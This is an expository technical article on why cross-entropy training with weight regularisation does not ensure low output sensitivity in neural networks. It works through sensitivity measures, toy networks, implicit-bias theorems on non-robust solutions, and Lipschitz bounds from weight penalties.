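# Why cross-entropy training with weight regularisation does not guarantee low-sensitivity networks

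## What output sensitivity is and how it is measured

Output sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes slightly. The topic drew wide attention after 2013, when researchers showed that accurate image classifiers could change their answer after a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the earliest explanations, in which Szegedy and colleagues treated a network as a sequence of operations, bounded how much each could amplify a disturbance, and found very large bounds. A large bound means that a network might amplify small changes, but does not prove that it does.

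Ordinary training does not address this amplification directly. It usually minimises a loss called cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the network's weights, and neither measures how much the output changes when the input changes. Training may still reduce sensitivity as a side effect. Determining whether it does requires choosing which output and what kind of change to measure, and researchers do not always make the same choices.

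### The classifier and its objective

A feedforward classifier takes an input vector $x$ (the pixel values of an image, say) and passes it through $L$ layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and sets every negative entry to zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_\ell = \max(0,\; W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad z = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L .$$

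The final layer has no ReLU. Its $m$ outputs $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the logits, one raw score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. Since the ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the network is piecewise linear. The input space splits into regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

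$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Only the differences between logits matter to it, because adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability where it was. Cross-entropy, for an example whose correct class is $y$, is $-\log p_y$. It is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The L2 penalty is the sum of all squared weights times a small constant $\lambda$. Over $N$ training examples the standard objective is therefore

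$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i; W) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|W_\ell\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|W_\ell\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W_\ell$.

No term in this formula measures how the outputs respond to a change in input. The cross-entropy term depends on the network only through its logits at the $N$ training inputs, the penalty depends only on the weights, and the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ appears in neither. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that minimising such an objective need not produce a network with reduced sensitivity. To illustrate this, they plotted sensitivity against training epochs (passes through the training data) for sample runs on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, and called the changes "irregular and without any clear pattern or trend". Sample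 runs on such a small dataset are weak evidence, and the argument rests more on the formula than on the plot. The missing term means that low sensitivity is not guaranteed, but it does not show what ordinary training does to sensitivity in practice.

### Four measures

The input Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate, $J_{ij} = \partial z_i / \partial x_j$ if the outputs are logits. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

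$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2} .$$

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, explain why this is a natural average. Add to the input a noise vector $\delta$ whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. For small noise the output changes by about $J\delta$, and the expected squared length of that change is

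$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sum_{j,j'} J_{ij}J_{ij'}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_j\delta_{j'}] = \sigma^2 \sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2 = \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 .$$

The cross terms with $j \neq j'$ vanish because the product of independent, zero-mean coordinates averages to zero. So the Frobenius norm is an average-case, local measure. Automatic differentiation computes the norm exactly at any chosen point, but the norm describes the effect of noise exactly only while the noise stays inside one linear region. Novak and colleagues took the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, not of the logits, and averaged its norm over test inputs.

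Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, skipped the derivative. They added Gaussian noise to the inputs, recorded the change in each logit, averaged the changes over the $m$ logits and took the variance of the result:

$$S = \mathrm{Var}_{x,\delta}\!\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(z_k(x+\delta) - z_k(x)\big)\right],$$

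with a further average over networks from repeated training runs. This too is an average-case measure near the data, but an estimated one, since it comes from sampling. It needs only forward passes, which made it more than ten times faster to compute than the Jacobian in their tests, and it takes in whatever bends the noise happens to cross.

$S$ averages the logits before taking the variance, so if one logit rises while another falls by the same amount, the changes cancel and don't affect $S$. $S$ therefore measures only the movement of the mean logit, which has no effect on the softmax. It can stand in for the movement of individual logits only if they vary more or less independently of one another. Forouzesh and colleagues make strong assumptions about the distribution of the weights when they derive a link between $S$ and the test loss, and they call the resulting approximation crude,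 though it matched their experiments better than one might expect.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(z) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2} .$$

The Lipschitz constant is a worst-case, global measure. For a ReLU network it equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all linear regions, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Restricting $x$ and $x'$ to a neighbourhood gives a local Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general, which makes it impractical for networks of ordinary size. Researchers instead report either an upper bound or an estimate from sampled gradients. The simplest upper bound is the product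 of the layers' spectral norms, which is usually far above the true value. An estimate can fall below the true constant, so it does not guarantee a limit on sensitivity. The paper also proves that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature, so the constant for the probabilities is at most half the constant for the logits.

Wang and colleagues' own measure starts from a range of inputs. Let every coordinate of $x$ vary by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. The set of all logit vectors the network can then produce is the reachable set, usually a complicated shape. The box volume is the volume of a box drawn around it:

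$$V(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \big(z_i^{\max} - z_i^{\min}\big),$$

where $z_i^{\min}$ and $z_i^{\max}$ are the ends of an interval that contains every reachable value of $z_i$. It is worst-case within the stated range and local to $x$. For small networks a solver can find the tightest intervals to within a numerical tolerance; the cheaper method that Wang and colleagues use in training gives wider intervals, hence an upper bound. Even the tightest box can be much larger than the reachable set inside it.

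### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two logits:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 - 2),$$
$$z_1 = 3h_1 + 2h_3, \qquad z_2 = 0.5\,h_2 .$$

We call it network A. At the input $x = (1, 1)$, its third hidden unit is off, so the logits near this input are $z_1 = 3x_1$ and $z_2 = 0.5x_2$. At the input itself, they are 3 and 0.5.

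The logit Jacobian has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9.25} \approx 3.04$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an expected squared logit change of $0.01 \times 9.25 = 0.0925$. The linear calculation is almost exact because the nearest bends in the function are ten standard deviations away. The mean logit is $1.5x_1 + 0.25x_2$, so the output-noise variance at this input is $0.01 \times (1.5^2 + 0.25^2) \approx 0.023$. If each input varies by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ in either direction, the first logit ranges from 2.7 to 3.3 and the second from 0.45 to 0.55, so the box volume is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$.

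The Lipschitz constant depends on the whole input space. Once $x_1$ passes 2, the third unit switches on and the slope of $z_1$ rises from 3 to 5. No region has a larger Jacobian, so the constant is 5, well above the local sensitivity at $(1,1)$. With only three hidden units, there are few enough regions to check by hand. Without that check, the product of the two layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{13} \approx 5.10$.

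Network B has only the first two hidden units and the logits $z_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $z_2 = -h_1 - h_2$. At the same input its logits are 2 and −2, so both networks predict the first class.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian | 3.04 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Output-noise variance of the logits, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.023 | 0 |
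| Lipschitz constant of the logits | 5 | 2 |
| Box volume of the logits, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Network A is more sensitive than B on every line except the last. Box volume multiplies the widths, so A's second logit, which barely changes, makes the product small however fast the first logit changes. The zero for B arises because its two logits always sum to zero, so their mean never changes, even though the gap between them changes by 2 for every unit of change in either input. The box can also be much larger than the set of outputs a network can reach. B's reachable set is a line segment, which has no area, but its box has an area of 0.16.

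The measures also disagree outside toy examples. Wang and colleagues trained one convolutional network per objective on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and scored each network on several measures. A network trained with a penalty on the spectral norms of the weights scored lower than the standard one on the Jacobian measure (12.49 against 17.47), yet its box volume was more than 15 times larger. They also trained one network to keep the Jacobian small and another to keep the box small, and each scored better than the other only on the measure it was trained to reduce. With one run per method, small gaps might be luck. A factor of 15 seems too large for that, although volume is an unusual scale on which to judge the size of a gap.

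### What rescaling the logits does

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant $c$, for instance by scaling the last layer's weights and biases by $c$, does not change which logit is highest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. But it multiplies the logit Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant of the logits by $c$, the output-noise variance by $c^2$, and the box volume over $m$ outputs by $c^m$. With ten classes, doubling the logits multiplies the volume by 1,024.

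Ratios of volumes therefore need to be converted to ratios of interval widths. The factor of 15 would result if each of the ten intervals were about 1.3 times wider. The box-trained network's volume was about 8,000 times smaller than the Jacobian-trained network's, which corresponds to intervals about 2.5 times narrower if all ten shrank equally. Its Jacobian measure was 2.8 times larger, so on a per-output scale the two networks differ by similar amounts on the two measures, but in opposite directions.

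Rescaling affects probabilities differently from logits. In network A, setting $c = 3$ triples the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian, from 3.04 to 9.12, but reduces that of the probability Jacobian by a factor of about 40, from 0.30 to about 0.007. Whether the network has become more or less sensitive therefore depends on which output is measured. The probability Jacobian shrinks because the slope of the softmax falls as the network becomes confident. With two classes, the derivative of $p_1$ with respect to the logit gap is $p_1(1-p_1)$, which approaches zero as $p_1$ approaches 0 or 1.

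Forouzesh and colleagues count this as a reason to measure sensitivity before the softmax, because a confidently wrong network has a tiny probability Jacobian and looks more stable than it is. Novak and colleagues saw the effect in their own data, where some misclassified inputs had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The evidence is split on which output is more informative. Novak and colleagues found that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian in fully connected networks. Forouzesh and colleagues found the opposite with four convolutional architectures on the image dataset CIFAR-10, where the correlation with test loss was 0.414 for the logit Jacobian and 0.116 for the probability Jacobian. The architectures differed, so neither result refutes the other. Any claim that training lowers sensitivity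 needs to specify which output was measured.

### Sensitivity to weights, and robustness

Output sensitivity is easy to confuse with sensitivity to the weights, which is studied in work on "flat minima" and concerns how much the loss changes when the trained parameters are perturbed. Novak and colleagues state explicitly that their measure concerns inputs. For a single linear unit $z = wx$, the derivative with respect to the input is $w$ and the derivative with respect to the weight is $x$, so a unit with a large weight and an input near zero is highly sensitive to its input but hardly sensitive to its weight.

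The other is robustness. A classifier is robust at an input, up to some size of perturbation, if no perturbation of that size or smaller changes the predicted class. How fast the logits move is half of this. The other half is how far they have to move, which depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. Suppose the network classifies $x$ correctly as class $y$, and let $L_{yj}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the difference $z_y - z_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ can shrink that difference by at most $L_{yj}\|\delta\|_2$, so class $y$ stays ahead of class $j$ as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $(z_y - z_j)/L_{yj}$. Taking the closest rival gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change:

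$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{L_{yj}} .$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses a coarser version, the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Lip}(z)$, which needs only one Lipschitz constant for the whole logit vector. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the difference of two coordinates can change by up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance the vector moves.

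For network A at $(1,1)$, the margin is 2.5 and the global Lipschitz constant of the logit difference is $\sqrt{25.25} \approx 5.02$, which certifies a radius of 0.50. The coarser formula certifies 0.35. The actual distance to the decision boundary is 0.82, larger than the certified radius because the global constant reflects a slope of 5 that occurs only beyond $x_1 = 2$. Network B has a margin of 4 and a constant of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, which certifies a radius of 1.41. This here equals the distance to its boundary. B is therefore more robust than A at this input, although it has the larger box volume. Rescaling the logits does not change these radii because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

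In a trained network, the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant may be only moderately smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For a model without special regularisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the smallest perturbation found by an attack was 1.82 times this quotient. The figure is only indicative, because they had to take the constant from the largest gradients they could find, which may understate it.

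As Brau and colleagues point out, this kind of certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and a confidently wrong network can have a wide certified radius around its mistake. Minimising sensitivity alone can also make a classifier useless. A constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero but cannot distinguish between classes, and Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions become the optimal solution of their own training method if the required radius is large enough.

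Rewarding a large logit margin does not guarantee a large radius, because the Lipschitz constant in the denominator of the radius formula can grow just as fast. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) describes cross-entropy as one of the losses that act as a differentiable substitute for maximising the logit margin, and adds that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger margin in the input space.

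## What cross-entropy rewards and what it leaves free

Two networks with the same logits at every training input have the same cross-entropy, however differently they behave between those inputs. Take a single input coordinate and two training points, $x=-1$ in the negative class and $x=+1$ in the positive class. With two classes the softmax depends only on the gap between the two logits, so one function $f(x)$ can stand for that gap. The probability of the positive class is then the sigmoid of $f$, and the loss $\ell$ on an example with label $y=\pm 1$ follows from it:

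$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}, \qquad \ell = \log\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big).$$

Let $f(x)=2x$ and $g(x)=2x+T(x)$, where $T$ is a zigzag that equals zero outside the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. From zero at $x=0.9$, $T$ falls to −5 at $x=0.95$, rises through zero at $x=1$ to 5 at $x=1.05$, and returns to zero at $x=1.1$. Both functions equal 2 at $x=1$ and −2 at $x=-1$, so both have a loss of 0.127, but their slopes at $x=1$ are 2 and 102. Moving the input from 1 to 0.95 lowers $f$ from 2 to 1.9, but it lowers $g$ from 2 to −3.1, which is the wrong class. Four ReLU units can build $T$, so a small network can represent $g$.

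The cross-entropy term is the same for $f$ and $g$. The L2 penalty is larger for $g$, because the zigzag needs large weights, but the penalty does not always favour the less sensitive of two networks with equal cross-entropy. The existence of $g$ also does not guarantee that training finds it. Gradient descent follows a particular path through the functions that fit the data, so the next step is to examine the gradient.

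### Why the logits keep growing

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy of an example with correct class $y$ is $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. The first term contributes −1 when $k=y$ and nothing otherwise, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y],$$

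the probabilities minus the labels. Network A from the earlier worked example has logits of 3 and 0.5 at the input $(1,1)$, hence probabilities of 0.924 and 0.076. If the first class is correct, the gradient is $(-0.076,\ 0.076)$, and a descent step on the logits raises the first and lowers the second. The network already classifies this input correctly, yet the gradient still widens the gap. It vanishes only when $p_y$ is exactly 1, which no finite gap can produce.

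Now suppose the network classifies every training point correctly, and multiply all its logits by $c>1$. The loss on one example becomes

$$\ell(c) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-c\,(z_y-z_j)}\Big).$$

When the network classifies every training point correctly, every gap $z_y-z_j$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks as the last layer is scaled up by a larger $c$. The loss keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it, so cross-entropy alone has no minimum at any finite weights. If even one training point is misclassified, at least one of its exponents is positive and its loss eventually grows in proportion to $c$, so scaling up without limit eventually raises the total loss.

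This scaling of the last layer's weights increases the logit Jacobian but not any certified radius, so cross-entropy rewards higher logit sensitivity that doesn't make the network more robust. The L2 penalty limits the scaling because it grows with the square of those weights. The scaling stops where a further increase would add more to the penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy.

### Calmer or more sensitive, depending on where one looks

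The simplest model with this behaviour has one weight. Let $p(x)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(wx)$, with the same two training points at +1 and −1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$ on each point. The logit has slope $w$ everywhere, and the probability has slope $w\,p(1-p)$, which depends on the input.

| $w$ | Loss | Slope of the logit | Slope of the probability at the data | Slope of the probability at the boundary |
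|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5 | 0.033 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 10 | 0.00045 | 2.5 |

As training raises $w$ from 1 to 10, the logit becomes ten times as sensitive. The probability becomes ten times as sensitive at the decision boundary, $x=0$, but more than 400 times less sensitive at the training points. Robustness does not change, because the boundary stays at zero, a distance of 1 from each training point.

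The probability can change by at most 1 between the two training points, and a larger $w$ concentrates that change in a narrower band of inputs. The band over which $p$ rises from 10% to 90% has width $4.4/w$, which is 0.88 for $w=5$ and 0.44 for $w=10$. Outside the band, the softmax (here a sigmoid) saturates, meaning that it is nearly flat. As $w$ grows, the slope of the probability at the training points rises to a peak of 0.224 at $w \approx 1.54$, then falls as the sigmoid saturates there. The sensitivity of a given output at a given input can therefore rise and then fall during a training run in which the loss only falls.

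An average over test inputs can hide most of this. With $w=10$, the probability slope at $x=0.1$ is 1.97, about 4,300 times the slope at $x=1$, so the average depends almost entirely on how many test inputs lie close to the boundary. Saturation also weakens any training penalty on the probability slope, because the slope is already close to zero at confidently classified inputs.

This growth is slow. With infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent follows a smooth curve called the gradient flow, and in this example $w$ obeys $dw/dt = 1/(1+e^{w})$. Starting from $w=0$, the solution satisfies $w+e^w=t+1$. The weight reaches 1 at time 2.7, 5 at time 152 and 10 at about time 22,000. Without a penalty it grows forever, roughly as the logarithm of training time. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda=0.001$, it stops at about 4.7.

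### A wide margin in weight space

Unlike a single weight, the weights of a network can grow in many directions, and the direction determines where the decision boundary lies. Soudry and colleagues (2018) and others showed that when a linear classifier is trained on linearly separable data, its weight vector turns towards the separator with the widest margin.

Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved a related result for networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate it for a network $\Phi(\theta;x)$ with parameters $\theta$ and a single output whose sign is the predicted class. The network has to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. A two-layer ReLU network without an output bias qualifies, with power 2. Suppose gradient flow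 on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the exponential loss $e^{-y\Phi}$ reaches a loss low enough that the network classifies every training point correctly. From then on the loss tends to zero, the length of $\theta$ tends to infinity, and the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ tends to that of a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\ \ge\ 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

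A stationary point here (a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, point) satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum but may not be even a local optimum. The loss contains no weight penalty, so the bias towards small weights relative to the margin comes from the descent itself.

For a linear classifier $\Phi=w\cdot x$, this problem is the same as maximising the distance from the data to the boundary, $y\,(w\cdot x)/\|w\|$. The vector $w$ is both the list of parameters and the derivative with respect to the input. In a two-layer network, these are different. The derivative with respect to the input is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the active neurons, where $w_j$ holds neuron $j$'s input weights and $v_j$ is its output weight. Its length depends on how many neurons are active at once and whether their contributions add up or cancel, but the length of $\theta$ does not measure either.

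An example from Vardi and colleagues makes the difference concrete. Take 100 input coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_{100}$ and 100 training points, where point $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and zero everywhere else. Half the points are positive and half negative. Two networks with one neuron per training point both fit the data:

$$\text{C:}\ \ \sum_{j} y_j\max(0,\ 0.2u_j-1), \qquad \text{D:}\ \ \sum_{j} y_j\max(0,\ 0.1u_j).$$

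C and D both output exactly 1 at every positive training point and −1 at every negative one. In C, the bias keeps a neuron off until its coordinate passes 5, so a small perturbation of a training point affects only one neuron. In D, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so any increase in a neuron's coordinate switches it on. Raising each of the 50 negative-class coordinates of a positive training point by 0.4 changes D's output from 1 to −1 and leaves C's output unchanged. This perturbation has length 2.83, and the input has length 10.

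| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at each training point | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Sum of squared parameters | 204 | 101 |
| Steepest slope at a training point | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Distance from a training point to the boundary | 5 | 1.4 |

D has the same cross-entropy as C and smaller weights, so it scores better on the standard objective for any positive $\lambda$. Leaving the biases out of the penalty, as many implementations do, narrows the gap to 104 for C against 101 for D but does not reverse it. D is also about 3.6 times as steep as C, and its boundary lies closer to the data by the same factor. The example compares only two networks, so it does not show where training ends up.

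### Where training ends up

Vardi and colleagues answer that question for a particular kind of data. Their training set has $m$ inputs, each of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, all nearly perpendicular to one another. If $q$ is the largest inner product between two different inputs, in absolute value, the theorem requires

$$m \ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(q+1)},$$

and each class must hold at least some fixed fraction of the examples. Inputs in random directions meet the condition as long as there are no more than about $\sqrt d/\log d$ of them.

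For such data a robust network exists. It assigns one neuron to each training input, as C does, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$. No classifier can do better than that order, since the training inputs themselves are only about that far apart. Yet at every stationary point of the margin problem, a much smaller perturbation changes the answer. There is a vector

$$\mathbf z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \|\mathbf z\| = O\big(\sqrt{d/m}\big),$$

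such that subtracting $\mathbf z$ from any positive training input, or adding it to any negative one, flips the prediction. When $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the inner products stay bounded, the length of $\mathbf z$ stays bounded too, while the inputs grow as $\sqrt d$. The result holds for any width and any initialisation, provided that gradient flow reaches zero loss.

The proof starts from the first-order conditions, which force each neuron's weights to be a combination of training inputs:

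$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$, 0 if it is off, and between 0 and 1 at the threshold. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore points towards the positive inputs that activate it and away from the negative ones. The next step is a lemma that, at a stationary point, the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on every training input.

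We now start at a positive input and move in the direction $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, each input's inner product with itself, $d$, outweighs its inner products with all the others. The move therefore never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight, and it raises the input to those with negative output weights. Some of the neurons with negative output weights may be off at the start, so the first part of the move only brings them to their thresholds. The rest lowers the network's output from 1 to −1 or below.

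The perturbation can be short because each of the $m$ examples contributes to the change in output, so the factor $\eta$ needs to be only of order $1/m$. The sum of $m$ nearly perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt d$ has length about $\sqrt{md}$, and multiplying it by $\eta$ gives a perturbation with length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.

The bound on $m$ keeps the training set smaller than the input dimension, which is unusual in practice. Vardi and colleagues also tested larger training sets, training two-layer networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Moving inputs along one shared direction, by a distance far below $\sqrt d$, still flipped the classification of every example whose output was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of all examples were in this group. The perturbation size was almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000. Few practitioners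 train to such a low loss, so the experiments support the theorem's account of the limit more than they describe ordinary training.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the restriction on training set size in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. In their setting the data come from $k$ clusters, each with a centre of length $\sqrt d$, a label and Gaussian noise around the centre. Only the centres have to be nearly perpendicular, so the number of training examples can far exceed the dimension. They also studied fresh test inputs, whereas the earlier work by Vardi and colleagues covered only the training inputs.

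With at least roughly $k\log^2 d$ training examples, every stationary point classifies nearly all test inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, built from the cluster centres, flips nearly all of those predictions. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is more robust than the trained network.

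The gap comes from a difference in slope. In the robust network, a test input activates a single neuron, and the output changes at a rate of order $1/\sqrt d$. A linear classifier that adds up all the positive centres and subtracts all the negative ones produces outputs of similar size, but it responds to perturbations along all $k$ centres at once, so its slope is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$, steeper by a factor of $\sqrt k$. The proof shows that the stationary points, although nonlinear, share this sensitivity. Rescaling cannot remove it, because the output and its slope change by the same factor.

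These theorems are strong evidence that cross-entropy does not select for low sensitivity even when a low-sensitivity solution is available. However, they cover only two-layer networks with two classes, no explicit weight penalty and training continued to the limit. The factor $\sqrt k$ matters only when there are many clusters. Frei and colleagues also make assumptions under which the data are linearly separable with high probability, which image datasets generally are not, although the same researchers conjecture that the result still holds with many more clusters.

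### Changing the activation, the labels or the training time

Later work keeps the clustered data and changes one other part of the setup at a time. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) changes the activation function to a polynomial ReLU, which raises the neuron's ReLU output to a power and rescales it. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights, so the neuron responds weakly unless the two are well aligned.

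Min and Vidal compared two classifiers on $K$ clusters whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In the first, each neuron points along the average of all the centres in one class, and a perturbation slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$ can cause a misclassification. In the second, each neuron points at an individual centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of length nearly $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between two centres. They conjectured that gradient flow from a small initialisation leads to the first classifier with ordinary ReLUs and to the second with polynomial ReLUs. At that stage they had proved the robustness results only for the two constructed classifiers, and had only experiments to support the claim that training reaches them.

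Proofs for both activations followed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting, with the second layer fixed. They analysed gradient descent with finite steps after a finite number of iterations, so the objection that the earlier theorems describe only an infinite limit does not apply to their result. Each neuron comes to point along the average of its class's centres, and accuracy under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ drops almost to zero. The proof makes the strong assumption that the dimension grows at least as the tenth power of the number of clusters. Their simulation, with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, falls far short of that but shows the same averaging, so the assumption may be needed only for the proof. For the polynomial ReLU, Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal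 GMMs*, proved that gradient flow finds a classifier with the best possible robustness on this kind of data, without any adversarial examples in training.

Li and colleagues also trained a network with cross-entropy on cluster labels instead of the original two class labels, then merged its answers into the two classes. With the cluster labels, gradient descent gives each neuron a single centre, and the merged classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. To test this on real images, they trained one network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and another on the same images with the classes merged into two groups of five. The network trained on ten classes kept more of its accuracy on the two-group task under attack.

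Cross-entropy does not measure robustness, even with finer labels. Li and colleagues constructed a network that has nearly perfect accuracy and a cross-entropy on the cluster labels that is exponentially small in $d$, but it fails under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Gradient descent instead reaches a robust network. The two networks have almost the same loss, so the path that training takes must determine which one it reaches.

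That path can also be slow where it leads to the right place. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons with training points at −1 and +1, the same data as in the sigmoid example, under the exponential loss. Here the margin in weight space and the margin in input space agree. Gradient flow and gradient descent both tend to a boundary at zero, the best position possible. For almost every starting point that already fits the data, however, gradient descent closes the remaining distance only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Once each neuron responds to just one of the two points, the boundary lies at

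$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where $w_1, w_2$ are the neurons' weights and $b_1, b_2$ their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that the initial weights determine, and the denominator grows only as $\ln t$. With the biases at zero, a common starting choice, the boundary begins in the ideal place, and training first pushes it away.

With initial weights of 2.5 and −0.5 and a step size of 0.05, the update rules in this example put the boundary about 0.08 from the centre after a million steps, so the margin is 8% smaller than the best possible. Reducing this shortfall to 1% would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. The shortfall is small compared with the factor of $\sqrt k$ that separates the robust and fragile networks on clustered data, so in these models the direction of training matters more than its speed. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be just as slow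 because the same two-neuron dynamics can arise inside them, but they prove the rate only for the small network.

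## What a penalty on the weights bounds

The L2 penalty stops the logits from growing without bound, and in a linear model it also controls their sensitivity exactly. In a model with one logit, $z = w\cdot x + b$, changing the input by $\delta$ changes the logit by $w\cdot\delta$, whose size is at most $\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when $\delta$ is parallel to $w$. So $\|w\|_2$ is the Lipschitz constant of the logit, and the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is $\lambda$ times its square. With several logits, $z = Wx + b$, the Jacobian is $W$ at every input, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

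This equality fails once the network has a hidden layer. The Jacobian of a deep network is a product of weight matrices, with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero, whereas the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each matrix. The penalty therefore limits how large the Jacobian can be but does not determine its size.

### From a sum of squares to a ceiling

When two inputs pass through the network, each layer's weight matrix multiplies the distance between them by at most its spectral norm. The bias has no effect because it cancels in the difference, and the ReLU never increases the distance because $|\max(0,s)-\max(0,t)| \le |s-t|$. After $L$ layers, the distance is therefore at most the original distance times the product of the spectral norms.

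The penalty contains Frobenius norms, but these are never smaller than the spectral norms. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions), and the spectral norm is the largest of them. The last step uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. If $S=\sum_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F^2$ is the sum that the penalty multiplies by $\lambda$, then

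$$\mathrm{Lip}(z)\ \le\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_2\ \le\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|W_\ell\|_F\ \le\ \Big(\frac{S}{L}\Big)^{L/2}.$$

For network A from the earlier worked example, the four quantities are 5, 5.10, 6.30 and 8.13. For network B they are 2, 2, 2.83 and 3.

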